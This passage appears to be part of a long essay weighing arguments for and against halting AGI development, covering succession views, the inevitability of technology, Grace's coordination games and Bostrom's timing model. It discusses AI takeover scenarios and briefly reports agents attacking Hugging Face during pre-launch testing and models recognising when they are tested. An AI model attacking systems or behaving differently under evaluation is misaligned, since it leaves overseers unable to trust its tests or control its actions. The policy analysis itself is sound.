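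Carlsmith separates two fears that people tend to confuse. One is that AI systems will kill people, steal from them and overthrow governments. The other is that AI systems with strange values will gain most of the power and use it to create a worthless future. To show the difference, he imagines humans who love paperclips but are kind, honest and law-abiding. They fill their garages with boxes of paperclips bought with their own money. In a liberal society, this is their own business, like collecting stamps or listening to awful music.

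Now suppose the paperclip lovers work harder, cooperate better and multiply faster than everyone else. They make society richer, never break a law, and will soon hold more power than all other groups combined. Carlsmith asks readers to assume that they will keep respecting everyone's rights, so other people keep their lives and very generous amounts of property, while most of the universe's resources go towards paperclips. He thinks this would be a catastrophic waste, but he compares it to one country beating another in a race to settle empty land, whereas killing people and taking their property is more like an invasion. People may respond to an invader with force that would not be justified against a rival who is winning fairly.

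Carlsmith's middle position is that if conscious AI systems already share the world with people, they should have some influence over its future. He argues that excluding them for not being human would be speciesism, and that excluding them for having different values would justify excluding a lot of humans. He doesn't extend this tolerance to AI systems that want to kill people, torture anyone or own slaves. He admits that it is hard to say exactly where the limits are, and that liberalism sometimes needs force to defend itself.

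This view is much more generous to AI than that of most opponents of AGI, but it also gives those opponents a reason for delay. Once such minds exist, people can't fairly switch them off or deny them all influence just because they turned out to want the wrong things, so people should decide which minds will share the world before anyone creates them. Carlsmith reports that Yudkowsky's main advice about AI moral patients with different values is not to create any until people are much more prepared. Carlsmith agrees, but fears that developers won't wait and that the world will need a better plan.

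### Mistakes that nobody can undo

If people wrongly refuse to build AI successors, they could still build them fifty years later, perhaps with a good theory of consciousness and better methods of alignment. But if people wrongly build them and humanity dies out, nobody can undo the mistake. A superintelligence might be able to grow new humans from stored DNA, but they would not be the people who died, and a system that had let humanity disappear might not try to bring it back.

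The reply is that a delay can become permanent. An authority strong enough to enforce a halt might keep it in place long after the reasons for it no longer applied, or a nuclear war might destroy civilisation before anyone built the successors. In either case, all the value the successors might have created would be lost.

An example with invented numbers illustrates the value of waiting to learn whether AI successors would flourish. Suppose a future run by humans is worth 1, a future of flourishing AI successors is worth 10, and a future of unfeeling machines is worth 0. If there is a 30% chance that the successors would flourish, replacing humanity now is worth 0.3 × 10 = 3 on average. If waiting would allow people to find out which kind of successor they would get, they could go ahead in the good case and keep the human future in the bad one, for an average value of 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 1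 = 3.7. If there is also a probability *d* that the delay becomes permanent and leaves only the human future, the value of waiting falls to 3.7 − 2.7*d*. Waiting is still better as long as *d* is below about 26%.

If flourishing successors are worth 1,000 instead of 10, waiting is better only if the chance of a permanent delay is below about 0.23%, because what humans stand to lose is tiny compared with what the successors might gain. The argument from irreversibility is therefore weakest against the successionists who expect the most from AI.

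They still have a reason to wait if the extra time would help people build better successors, rather than only recognise bad ones. If a delay raised the chance of flourishing from 30% to 60%, it would be worthwhile even with a nearly 50% risk that it never ended. Since developers can't yet test for consciousness or reliably give an AI system good values, an improvement that large is quite possible, but not guaranteed.

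These calculations leave out people who might die waiting for cures that AGI could provide, a loss that Matthew Barnett emphasises. They also assume that anyone may gamble with humanity if the average outcome is good enough. Someone who thinks people have a right not to be killed or pushed aside would reject replacement by force even if the successors were certain to flourish.

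## Whether people can choose not to build a technology

Some supporters of AGI think people can't choose to wait, because someone will build it whatever anyone else decides. If so, opposition is pointless, however good the reasons for it, and can at most change who builds AGI first.

### Sutton's four steps

Richard Sutton, who welcomes succession, told Patel that he also considers it inevitable, for four reasons:

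1. No government or organisation speaks for humanity as a whole, and people don't agree on how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence functions.
3. They won't stop at the human level, and will go on to superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent agents will gain resources and power.

He concludes that power will pass either to AI or to humans whom AI has enhanced. Even if every step of his argument is right, it doesn't show that AI will replace people, because enhanced humans could hold power instead.

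The first step is true, but it rules out a halt only if refusing a technology requires a single decision-maker. Many separate decisions can also add up to a deliberate choice, as when researchers turn down jobs, investors withdraw money, legislatures pass laws and governments sign treaties. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, notes that the whole world coordinates on not eating sand because hardly anyone would gain from eating it. People also avoid wearing Victorian clothes in the street, even if they find them more beautiful than modern ones, because others would think it strange. Bostrom thought that restraining competition in general might take a global authority, but refusing one technology requires much less.

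Sand is an easy case because nobody is tempted. *What if we just…didn't build AGI?* (Nate Sharpe, 2025) gives a harder one. In the 1970s, biologists who had learned to combine DNA from different organisms paused some of their experiments and met at Asilomar in California to write safety guidelines. They later resumed the work, so this is a precedent for a pause rather than a ban.

Sutton gives no date for his second step, and "eventually" could mean in two hundred years. He also assumes that research will continue, which a halt would prevent. But his argument may not need this step. Developers have already built very capable systems without understanding how they work, and they might reach AGI the same way.

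The third step is a prediction about what people will decide. It has some support, since people kept improving chess programs after the programs reached grandmaster level. But a better chess program doesn't endanger anyone, so nobody had a reason to stop.

The fourth step is doubtful as a claim about people, because brilliant physicists often work for much less brilliant politicians. It is more convincing when the gap in intelligence is as large as the one between humans and chimpanzees. Even then, it applies mainly to systems that act independently, whereas Aguirre's Tool AI would give power to its owners. If the step is right, it is also a reason to oppose AGI, because people who fear losing control make nearly the same prediction.

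Even if all four steps hold, succession could turn out badly, as Sutton accepts. People would then have good reason to delay it, just as doctors postpone deaths they can't ultimately prevent.

### What simultaneous invention shows

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil founded Mechanize, a company whose goal is to automate all work. In *The future of AI is already written* (2025), they argue that people will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order, whatever they choose. They compare humanity to a stream running into a valley, where barriers can delay the water but can't keep it from reaching the bottom.

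Their main evidence is that inventors often arrive at the same idea independently. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France discovered the same process for making aluminum without knowing of each other's work. Isolated societies also develop similar technologies and institutions. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs had been separate from Europe for more than 10,000 years, but they too had irrigation, street grids, tax officials and professional soldiers.

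Estimates of how often people independently make the same invention or discovery vary widely. Brian Potter's *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* examines about 190 historic inventions from 1800 to 1970. For 105 of them, more than one person or team had described a workable version or seriously tried to build one. For 72, more than one had succeeded or come close. Lemley's *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* says that almost all significant new technologies were invented independently by two or more teams at nearly the same time. But Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* finds that only about 2 to 3% of scientific papers have a simultaneous rival.

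Both findings can be right, because important problems attract more people. If the chance that someone else publishes an idea is *p* each year, the chance that nobody has done so after *n* years is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For an ordinary paper, with *p* at 2 to 3%, the chance that the idea is still unpublished after twenty years is 54 to 67%. If *p* is 10%, as it might be for an important idea, that chance falls to 12%. Clancy concludes that the main developments in science and technology would probably still happen without any one discoverer, but that many of the lesser ones would not.

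Several rich companies are pursuing AGI, so if one of them withdrew, the others would very probably carry on. This is a serious objection to trying to stop AGI by persuading a single company. It is a much weaker objection to laws or norms that affect every developer, because these could stop all of them at once.

Potter's list also contains only things that people invented, so it can't show how often people leave a possible technology alone. In *Technocalvinism*, a reply to the Mechanize essay, Drago offers the Aztecs as a counterexample. They put wheels on children's toys but didn't use wheels for transport. Some historians attribute this to a lack of animals to pull carts, but Drago points out that people could have pushed wheelbarrows.

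### Eventually, soon and in this form

The claim that someone will eventually be able to build AGI is much weaker than the claim that today's companies will soon build AGI that works without people. Simultaneous invention supports the weaker claim fairly well, but even valuable technologies can arrive long after they become possible. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mold killed bacteria. According to Grace, nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, although bacterial infections were killing about 300,000 Americans a year. In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), Matthijs Maas describes an even longer delay, in which people in England neglected mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them.

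Barnett and colleagues accept that people can delay a technology. This is a large concession, because many opponents of AGI are asking for a delay. A ten-year delay might allow real progress on alignment, even if AGI arrived at the end of it.

Human choices have also sped up AI development. Drago notes that OpenAI began as a nonprofit with a billion dollars pledged by donors who expected no return, and that Google published the design behind today's language models when keeping it secret would have been more profitable. If people could speed AI up by putting other aims ahead of profit, they can presumably slow it down in the same way.

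The Mechanize essay makes a better case about the form that AI will take. Someone has to be present to use a vacuum cleaner, whereas robots could clean a thousand rooms with nobody there. Barnett and colleagues infer that companies will always end up preferring AI that replaces workers to AI that assists them. Drago replies that coal and oil were once far cheaper than renewable energy, but governments subsidised renewables until they became competitive. This example shows that people can change which technology is cheapest, but not that they can hold on to one that stays more expensive. Tools that need a human operator might always cost more than systems that don't.

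### When restraint has worked

Barnett and colleagues think restraint fails whenever a technology offers quick and overwhelming advantages that nothing else can provide. They dismiss the decline of nuclear power in the United States as a counterexample, because Americans could burn coal and gas instead. They also list failures of restraint, including Britain's attempt to stop exports of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, when smugglers got the machines out anyway. In the 1990s the US government tried to restrict strong encryption, but gave up within about five years as the software spread over the internet. Encryption is a worrying precedent for AI, because people can copy a finished AI model just as easily.

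Drago objects that this theory is unfalsifiable, because its defenders can say afterward that a technology's advantages were decisive if people built it and too small if they didn't. Estimating the advantages beforehand avoids this problem. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* does this for geoengineering, which would deliberately alter the climate to limit warming, and puts its value at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century. Opposition from scientists has held back even the research. But the whole world would share those benefits, while a company that builds AGI expects to keep much of the profit.

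Maas adds that people tend to underestimate how often restraint succeeds, because they remember the weapons that states built and forget the ones that were only planned. The physicist Edward Teller, for example, planned a bomb about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, and nobody built it. Strong restraint can also be mistaken. Grace's list of technologies that people have slowed down for safety or ethical reasons includes some very useful ones. American regulators blocked human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacterium kills about 500,000 people a year.

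*Human cloning.* Scientists in Scotland cloned Dolly the sheep in 1996, and many people expected a cloned human baby to follow. In 2005 the United Nations adopted a non-binding declaration against human cloning by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. A United Nations University report later called cloning inevitable. About 50 member states had banned it by then and about 140 had not, according to BioEdge's *UN group calls for ban on cloned babies*. No cloned baby has been confirmed since. Greely (2020), in *A real mystery*, finds this puzzling because so many countries never passed a ban. He would like to think people realized that a clone wouldn't be very special. Barnett and colleagues accept cloning as a real counterexample, but note that any competitive advantage would take decades to appear.

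In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited as embryos to protect them from HIV. Scientists in China and abroad condemned him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China* describes how leading researchers then called for a moratorium on such births. Many countries already had rules against the practice; *Legal reflections on the case of genome-edited babies* cites a survey of 39 countries in which 25 banned it by law and four by guidelines. He went ahead despite the rules, but his experiment didn't start a race to produce more gene-edited babies.

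The United States gave up its offensive biological weapons program in 1969, and a treaty banning these weapons took effect in 1975. The Soviet Union signed the treaty and then secretly expanded its program through Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and the government blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. Russia admitted the program only in 1992. The treaty had no inspectors, so a major power could break it for almost twenty years. Even so, most countries have never tried to build such weapons.

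Barnett and colleagues regard nuclear weapons as the true test of whether people can choose not to build a technology, because no other weapon can replace them. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. Maas reports that between 31 and 38 states started or considered a nuclear weapons program and that most gave it up. South Africa dismantled bombs it had already built. This record is better than the Mechanize essay suggests, but it concerns limiting the spread of a weapon that already existed. If a single uncontrolled AGI could cause an existential catastrophe, limiting AGI to nine owners would not be enough.

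*Ozone-depleting chemicals.* Refrigerators and spray cans once used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which damage the layer of the atmosphere that blocks ultraviolet light. Governments agreed to phase them out in the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which every UN member later joined, and production of the chemicals it covers has fallen by about 99%. In 2018 scientists found from air samples that someone was emitting a banned CFC again. They traced much of it to eastern China, and the emissions soon fell. Of these five cases, this is the clearest example of countries giving up a profitable technology they were already using.

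The conditions that helped in these cases apply to AGI only in part:

| Technology | What made restraint easier | Does AGI share it? |
|---|---|---|
| Human cloning | Little profit, and benefits that would take decades | No. AI already earns money and each improvement can earn more |
| Embryo editing | Small demand, and scientists who depend on their reputation | Partly. Developers need scarce experts, but demand is enormous |
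| Biological weapons | Armies had other weapons, and germs can infect the side that uses them | Partly. AGI could also harm its makers, but it has many peaceful uses |
| Nuclear weapons | Scarce materials, large plants and protection by allies | Partly. Training needs scarce chips and large data centers, but methods spread easily |
| CFCs | Few producers, good substitutes and violations that show up in the air | Partly. Few companies lead the field and narrow AI can replace some uses, but no air sample reveals a secret project |

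The largest difference between AGI and Sharpe's historical examples is the payoff. Sharpe acknowledges that the economic and military incentives for AGI may be far larger, and that the same chips and methods serve both safe and dangerous AI. Maas makes a similar point about technologies that states abandoned on their own, which often took a long time to develop and earned nothing until they were finished, whereas AI companies can sell every intermediate version. In 2022, Maas also thought that AI lacked the public hostility that had helped stop other technologies. That has changed, at least in the United States, where polls in 2026 found large majorities worried about the speed of AI.

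Grace argues that the payoff from building AGI depends on how dangerous it is. A machine that would probably kill its owner is worth less than nothing to the owner, however impressive it is. If developers and governments believed this about AGI, they would have little reason to build it. Most of them evidently don't believe it, or they think somebody else will build AGI anyway.

### How belief in inevitability can make itself true

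Grace uses a simple game to show why expectations matter. Two countries each decide whether to build AGI, and building costs 1 point. If either builds it, there is a 50% chance of a disaster in which both lose 10. If there is no disaster and only one country has built it, that country takes 10 from the other. If both have built it, neither takes anything. The average results are as follows, with country A's result first:

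| | B refrains | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A refrains** | 0, 0 | −10, −1 |
| **A builds** | −1, −10 | −6, −6 |

If A builds alone, for example, it spends 1 and has equal chances of losing 10 and gaining 10, for an average of −1, so it would do better to refrain and get 0. But if B is going to build, A loses 10 on average by refraining and only 6 by building. Each country therefore wants to do whatever it expects the other to do. It is stable for neither to build or for both to build, and both countries prefer the first outcome.

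If A thinks B will build with probability *q*, A can expect −1 − 5*q* from building and −10*q* from refraining, so building is better when *q* is above 20%. Two countries can thus both build AGI even if neither wants it for its own sake. One starts because it wrongly believes that the other probably will, and the other sees this and builds too, which makes the belief true.

The result depends heavily on the chance of disaster. With these payoffs, if that chance is below 45%, a country does best to build regardless of what its rival does, and if it is above 90%, to refrain regardless. At 5%, the median estimate among AI researchers, the game would therefore be an ordinary arms race. But in this game a disaster for everyone is no worse than losing to a rival, which is hard to accept if the disaster is extinction. If disaster takes away 100 points instead of 10, and everything else stays the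 same, a chance of disaster above about 8% is enough to make refraining the best response to a rival who also refrains. The mean estimate in the same survey, 16.2%, is well above that.

More competitors make restraint harder. Suppose A faces five independent rivals instead of one, and the payoffs depend only on whether at least one of them builds. The chance that at least one builds would reach the 20% threshold if each rival had a 4.4% chance of building. This is one reason a halt might be easier to arrange while only a few companies can build the most advanced systems.

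Grace also describes a more complicated model in which a country divides its effort between speed and safety. In one version, AGI that nobody has made safe has a 7% chance of causing doom, and the rival puts everything into speed. The country still does best to put everything into safety, because half of its safety work also helps the rival, and this is worth more than a better chance of winning. The model shows that a rival's decision to race isn't enough to make racing wise, but it doesn't prove that racing is a mistake, because the best choice changes with the numbers assumed.

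Häggström (2024), in *On optimism and pessimism*, thinks excessive pessimism about coordination is especially dangerous because convincing a government that its rivals will never hold back gives it a reason to race. Overestimating the difficulty of alignment, by comparison, doesn't make the technical problem much harder. He criticizes a 2024 report by the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner, which urged the United States to race because China would. He says he has little evidence about what China would do, but notes that its leaders are nervous about powerful technology companies and might not want to build something that could take power from them.

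The Mechanize essay ends by inviting software engineers to "help accelerate the inevitable". Drago thinks this contradicts the claim that automation is inevitable, because nobody would need to recruit people for something that was bound to happen. That is a little unfair to Barnett and colleagues, who think full automation will come anyway but want it sooner because it could bring cures and abundance. But Drago is right that talented people are scarce in AI, and that engineers who believe they can't prevent AGI are more likely to help build it.

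Changing people's beliefs won't always be enough. A country that wrongly assumes its rival isn't building AGI may suffer for it. In Grace's game, each country needs good reason to think the chance of the other building is below 20%, and a promise alone may not provide that when the other country could gain so much by breaking it.

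## Whether the benefits of a halt could outweigh its costs

About 170,000 people die every day, or about 62 million a year, most of them from ageing and diseases that a superintelligence might be able to cure. At that rate, more than 600 million people would die during a ten-year halt. If AGI would bring those cures, it might save most of them, so supporters of a halt have to show that halting would prevent something worse.

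Bostrom (2026) builds his analysis in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* around this cost. Yudkowsky and Soares warn that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies. Bostrom replies that everyone will also die if nobody builds it. Some writers compare building AGI to Russian roulette, but he thinks it is more like heart surgery that might kill a patient who would certainly die without it.

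Bostrom's paper takes a person-affecting view and counts only the interests of people alive now. He leaves future generations for later work and states that his results do not by themselves support any policy.

### Launching now or never

Suppose people have *L*₀ years left to live on average without AGI and *L*₁ years with it, and that launching AGI carries a probability *p* of killing everyone at once. Launching gives people (1 − *p*) × *L*₁ years on average. This is more than *L*₀ whenever

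*p* < 1 − *L*₀/*L*₁

Bostrom sets *L*₀ at 40 years, roughly global life expectancy minus the age of a typical person. For *L*₁, he assumes that medicine could keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. The threshold is then 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. Someone who cared only about their life expectancy should therefore prefer AGI with a 96% chance of immediate death to never having AGI. If AGI added only 20 years to people's lives, the threshold would be 33%, or 67% if it also made life twice as good.

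Few people would take such a gamble. As Bostrom notes, most would refuse a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately. One reason is that people care more about the near future than the distant future. If each year counts for 3% less than the one before, a year of life a century from now is worth about 5% as much as this year. The 1,400 years are then equivalent to about 33, and the 40 years to about 18, so the threshold falls from 97% to 44%. People may also value extra years less when they already have many.

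### When waiting is worthwhile

The 97% figure also assumes that nobody can launch AGI later, when it might be safer. Suppose instead that safety research removes 10% of the remaining risk every year. Waiting a year then makes the launch safer, but some people die in the meantime. Bostrom derives a formula for the best launch date, and it follows from his formula that waiting is worthwhile as long as the risk is above

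(*m*₀ − *m*₁) ÷ (*m*₀ + *r*)

Here *m*₀ is the annual death rate before AGI (1/40), *m*₁ is the rate after it (1/1,400), and *r* is the speed at which the risk declines (about 0.105 for a 10% annual reduction). With these numbers, allowing people to wait lowers the threshold from 97% to about 19%. The median and mean estimates from the 2023 survey of AI researchers, 5% and 16.2%, are still below that, which would favor launching at once.

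The table shows how the answer changes as Bostrom adds assumptions, with safety research still removing 10% of the risk each year. The delays come from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, and the now-or-never thresholds follow from the same assumptions.

| Assumption added | Now-or-never threshold | Best delay if risk is 20% | If risk is 50% | If risk is 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None: all years count equally | 97% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
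| Each year counts 3% less than the last | 44% | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Life after AGI is twice as good | 72% | None | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| Extra years matter less in a long life | 61% | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

It can be right to wait even if AGI would make life much better, because the better that life would be, the more people lose if the launch kills them first. With 3% annual discounting and 10% annual safety progress, waiting would be worthwhile whenever the risk of the launch killing them is above about 34%, even if life after AGI were infinitely good.

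A short delay or none can be best when safety research is either very fast or very slow. If the initial risk is 50% and research removes 90% of it each year, the best delay is under two years, because most of the risk is soon gone. If research removes only 1% a year, and all years count equally, the best choice is to launch immediately, because waiting reduces the risk so little. But discounting later years by 3% in the slow case raises the best delay from zero to 29 years. Nobody knows how fast safety research will reduce the risk, or even how to measure it, so these figures are illustrations rather than estimates.

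The model also overstates how many people would die during a short delay. Bostrom assumes a constant risk of death and a remaining life expectancy of 40 years, which means that 2.5% of people die each year. The actual rate is about 0.75% (62 million deaths a year among about 8.2 billion people), because most people are young and most deaths come late in life. Using the actual rate for the next year, and changing nothing else in the undiscounted model, lowers the threshold for waiting from 19% to about 6%. In the model, launching would still be better at the survey's median of 5%, but a delay would now be better at its mean of 16.2%.

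The best launch date also differs from person to person. In Bostrom's model without discounting, and with 10% annual safety progress, someone who expects to live another 10 years should want AGI as soon as the risk falls below about 48%, while someone with 60 years left should wait until it is below 13%. Bostrom argues that people who are old, ill or poor generally have less to lose and more to gain, so a government that gave extra weight to the worst off would have a reason to launch earlier. This is a difficulty for supporters of a halt, many of whom can expect to live until it ends.

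However, AGI may not be the only way to save these people. If other medicine raised remaining life expectancy to 200 years, the threshold in the same model would fall to about 4%. Bostrom accepts that effective treatments for ageing could justify a much longer wait. He also accepts that narrower AI might produce them, though he thinks this is more plausible if AGI is decades away. A halt that still allowed tools like AlphaFold would lead to fewer deaths than one that stopped all medical AI, but anyone whom only AGI could have saved in time would still die.

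### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

Bostrom sums up his findings with the phrase "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He suggests moving quickly until AGI is technically possible, then being ready to pause before putting it into full use.

His reason is that researchers may learn much more about safety once they have the actual system to study. Until then they must work on weaker systems and guess which results will carry over. In his main examples, safety research removes risk at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years after AGI becomes possible, then 25% a year for the next year, and more slowly after that. Research over these 1.3 years removes about 48% of the risk. Over the same time before AGI, at 5% a year, it would remove only about 6%.

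In one of these examples, AGI is five years away and the initial risk is 50%. If nobody can change when AGI becomes possible, the best plan is to pause for 1.3 years once it is. If people can speed up development, the best plan is to reach AGI immediately and then pause for 1.3 years, which moves the launch five years earlier. But at an initial risk of 80%, it is better to take the full five years to reach AGI and then pause for 2.2 years.

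Bostrom also considers a developer who doesn't know how dangerous the system is but can test it. The risk could be anything from 1% to 99%, and a more dangerous system is more likely to fail each test. The developer does best by setting no fixed launch date and launching early if the system keeps passing and late if it keeps failing. In the example where AGI is five years away and safety improves by 5% a year until then, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 20% to 17%.

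These results depend on the system being safe to study. In Bostrom's model a catastrophe can happen only at launch, but OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a pre-launch test. A much more capable system might do its worst damage during testing too. Tests also reveal less about a system that can recognise them, as some of Anthropic's newer models seem to. If researchers can't safely learn much from a finished AGI, there is little reason to hurry to build one.

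Other reasons to prefer a late pause don't depend on what researchers learn. Bostrom warns that a pause that came too early might seem pointless and make people less willing to pause again when it mattered. Chips and algorithms might also keep improving while training was paused, so AI could advance in a sudden, dangerous jump when the pause ended. But waiting until AGI exists means asking its owners to hold back just when it is most valuable to them.

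### Häggström's criticism and Bostrom's replies

Bostrom's paper shocked the mathematician Olle Häggström, who counts Bostrom among the greatest influences on his thinking about AI. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects that the paper leaves out future generations, whom Bostrom's earlier work did so much to defend, and that it measures people's wellbeing but mostly ignores what they want. He doubts that ordinary people would accept a 95%, 20% or even 1% risk of being killed by AI in 2030 for a chance to live to 1,000. He is especially troubled that Bostrom never mentions consent.

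Häggström also accuses Bostrom of a motte-and-bailey tactic, which means advancing a bold claim and retreating to a modest one when challenged. Readers may conclude that the world should hurry towards superintelligence, but if critics call that reckless, Bostrom can answer that he only worked out what one moral view implies. Häggström thinks Bostrom is responsible for choosing to publish this analysis first and leaving future generations for later work, because humanity may not survive that long if the race goes badly.

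Bostrom answered similar complaints in the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He said he would not defend the person-affecting view as the correct one, but that it might be part of a more plausible view. He compared this to a parliament in which several moral theories have seats, so it is worth knowing how each would vote. When a commenter complained that the analysis put a social planner in charge of the patient's surgery, he replied that a patient can make the final decision and still want someone to work out the odds. He conceded people might well quote the paper as a vague argument for acceleration.

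Bostrom pointed out that the paper does discuss people's concern for their families. He thinks that caring about one's children is a reason to wait, that caring about one's parents is a reason to hurry, and that the two roughly cancel out. One commenter argued that governments care a great deal about people who are not yet born, citing climate policy and nuclear waste storage. Bostrom answered that governments spend far more on their present citizens, so a view that counts only existing people describes their behavior better than one that counts everyone equally. The commenter replied that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to human extinction as long as everyone alive today is happy.

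Most people probably think that future generations matter somewhat, though less than people alive today. Even modest concern for them would allow a much longer delay. In Bostrom's model without discounting, if the initial risk is 20% and safety research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, the best delay for existing people is 8 months. If they were willing to give up a tenth of their own expected years for later generations, they could wait about 11 years, and the risk at launch would be about 6% instead of 19%. Bostrom's analysis therefore shows that delay has a serious downside, but whether that downside is too great depends on how much future people matter.

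### Counting future generations

Bostrom had reached a very different conclusion more than twenty years earlier by taking an impersonal view, which judges outcomes by all the value they contain. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) assumed that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, has about 10 trillion stars and that each could support 10 billion people. He estimated that each second of delay in settling the supercluster would lose more than 10 trillion potential human lives.

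Bostrom concluded that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than going as fast as possible. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a short delay wastes only a tiny fraction of what a civilisation could achieve, whereas extinction would waste all of it. If the future could last *T* years, a delay that reduces the chance of losing it by Δ*p* is worthwhile if it is shorter than about Δ*p* × *T*. For a future of a billion years, a reduction of one percentage point would justify a delay of up to about 10 million years, and a ten-year halt would be worthwhile if it reduced the risk by more than about one in a hundred million.

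The 2003 paper noted that someone who cares only about existing people can't reason this way, because those people may die of old age before the benefits arrive. Such a person has to balance speed against safety, and the 2026 paper works out how. Bostrom's two papers give different answers because they count the interests of different people, so they don't contradict each other.

*Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* argues that people can reliably predict only the short-term consequences of AI policy, and that it is wrong to impose great and certain harm on people alive today for speculative benefits over billions of years. This is a good objection to detailed plans for the distant future. It is weaker against arguments about extinction, because the main long-term consequence of extinction, the absence of later humans, is easy to predict. But a supporter of delay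 also has to show that the delay would reduce the risk of extinction, which is much harder to predict. A badly designed halt might increase the risk by moving research to more reckless developers.

### Barnett's challenge

Matthew Barnett of Mechanize thinks that the argument from astronomical waste does not apply to AI in the way its supporters assume. If an asteroid killed everyone, there might never be another civilisation, but AI systems that killed everyone might go on to build their own, which could be full of happy and intelligent beings. A utilitarian who counted everyone's wellbeing equally would then consider the loss much smaller than the loss of the whole future. Barnett suspects that many people who call their case for delay utilitarian actually rely on a preference for the human species.

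His challenge can be written as a formula. Let a future led by humans be worth 1, and let *v* be the value of a future run by AI systems that had taken over. If a delay lowers the probability of a takeover by Δ*p*, it gains

Δ*p* × (1 − *v*)

of the long-run value. Suppose the delay lowers that probability by one percentage point. If the AI systems would feel nothing and create nothing worthwhile, *v* is 0 and the gain is 1% of the future. If their civilisation would be 90% as good as a human one, *v* is 0.9 and the gain is only 0.1%.

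But 0.1% of a billion years is a million years, so someone who accepts the reasoning in *Astronomical Waste* should favor a long delay even when *v* is 0.9, as long as the delay lowers the risk. A ten-year delay that cuts the risk by one percentage point would be worthwhile unless *v* were above 0.999999. Barnett's challenge succeeds on impersonal grounds only if AI successors would on average be almost exactly as good as humans, or better.

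One argument against a halt is that nobody knows what an AI civilisation would be like, and it could as easily turn out much better than a human one as much worse. If it were equally likely to be worthless or twice as valuable as a human one, its average value would be the same as a human civilisation's, and lowering the risk of a takeover would gain nothing in the long run. Whether the odds are this even depends on whether AI successors would be conscious and have good values. Developers can't yet ensure either, so it is hard to defend the assumption that the average values would be close. Even if they were equal, it could be worth waiting to find out which kind of successor humanity would get.

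Barnett separately considers the deaths of existing people. He thinks it would be terrible if AI killed everyone alive, but he also counts those who die while waiting for cures. In one of his examples, the risk of catastrophe is 2% and a ten-year pause would halve it. About 68 million people would die each year, or 680 million over the decade, which is 8.3% of the world's population. If AI-enabled medicine could have saved them all, the pause would expose existing people to an 8.3% chance of death to avoid a 1% chance.

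On these assumptions, the pause makes sense for existing people only if it lowers the risk by more than about 0.8 percentage points a year. If the risk were 30% and a decade of research halved it, the pause would lower it by an average of 1.5 points a year. If AGI could save only a quarter of the people who would otherwise die, the pause would need to lower the risk by only about 0.2 points a year. Much of the disagreement between Barnett and supporters of a pause therefore comes from different estimates of the risk and of how much a pause would reduce it.

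Barnett also questions whether people care much about the survival of the species. He imagines a choice between two futures. In one, everyone alive enjoys another hundred years in a utopia and then dies painlessly, after which conscious aliens settle the Earth. In the other, everyone suffers for two years and dies in pain, and a new set of humans takes their place. He expects most people to choose the utopia, even though it ends in human extinction. They probably would, but the example only shows that survival does not outweigh every other consideration. The same people might still give up a lot to prevent extinction.

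### Precaution and rights

All these calculations depend on probabilities that nobody knows. The precautionary principle is a rule for such situations. Under the version adopted at the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro, governments should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against a threat of serious or irreversible damage. By this rule, they need not wait for proof that AGI would kill everyone before they act, but they would still have to judge whether a halt is worth its cost.

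Stronger versions of the precautionary principle forbid an activity until its supporters prove that it is safe. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that such a rule would forbid almost everything, including the precautions themselves. Nobody can prove that a halt is safe either, since it could lead to deaths that AGI would have prevented, for example by stopping a pandemic.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner avoids this problem by limiting the precautionary principle to certain cases. He thinks people should choose the option with the least bad worst outcome when they can't estimate the probabilities reliably, when some outcomes are unacceptable, and when they care little about gains beyond what the safe option guarantees. AGI meets the first two conditions fairly well. Experts' estimates of the chance of catastrophe range from a few per cent to above 95%, and nearly everyone finds extinction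 unacceptable. Whether it meets the third depends on who is choosing. A healthy 30-year-old might be content with an ordinary lifespan and see no need to risk it, but someone with terminal cancer has no safe option. The precautionary argument for delay is therefore strong for most people but weakest for the terminally ill, who would be hurt most by delay.

A different objection is that no average can justify killing people who never agreed to take the risk. Bostrom notes that *p* could also stand for the share of the population that a launch is expected to kill. His now-or-never rule would then permit killing 96% of humanity for certain so that the other 4% could live for 1,400 years, because the average would be 56 years instead of 40. Almost everyone would call this mass murder. Bostrom can reply that a 96% risk shared by everyone is fairer than a plan that picks out victims, since each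 person has the same chance of the benefit. That is a real difference, but people who share a risk equally can still object that they never consented to it.

The surgery comparison obscures this problem because a surgical patient risks only his own life. Suppose instead that a dying man could be cured by an engineered virus that had a 5% chance of escaping and killing everyone else. He would have an excellent reason to want the treatment, but his neighbors could fairly refuse to let him have it, even if the virus could cure thousands of people. Those who need AGI to survive have a strong claim to help, but that does not obviously give them a right to endanger everyone else.

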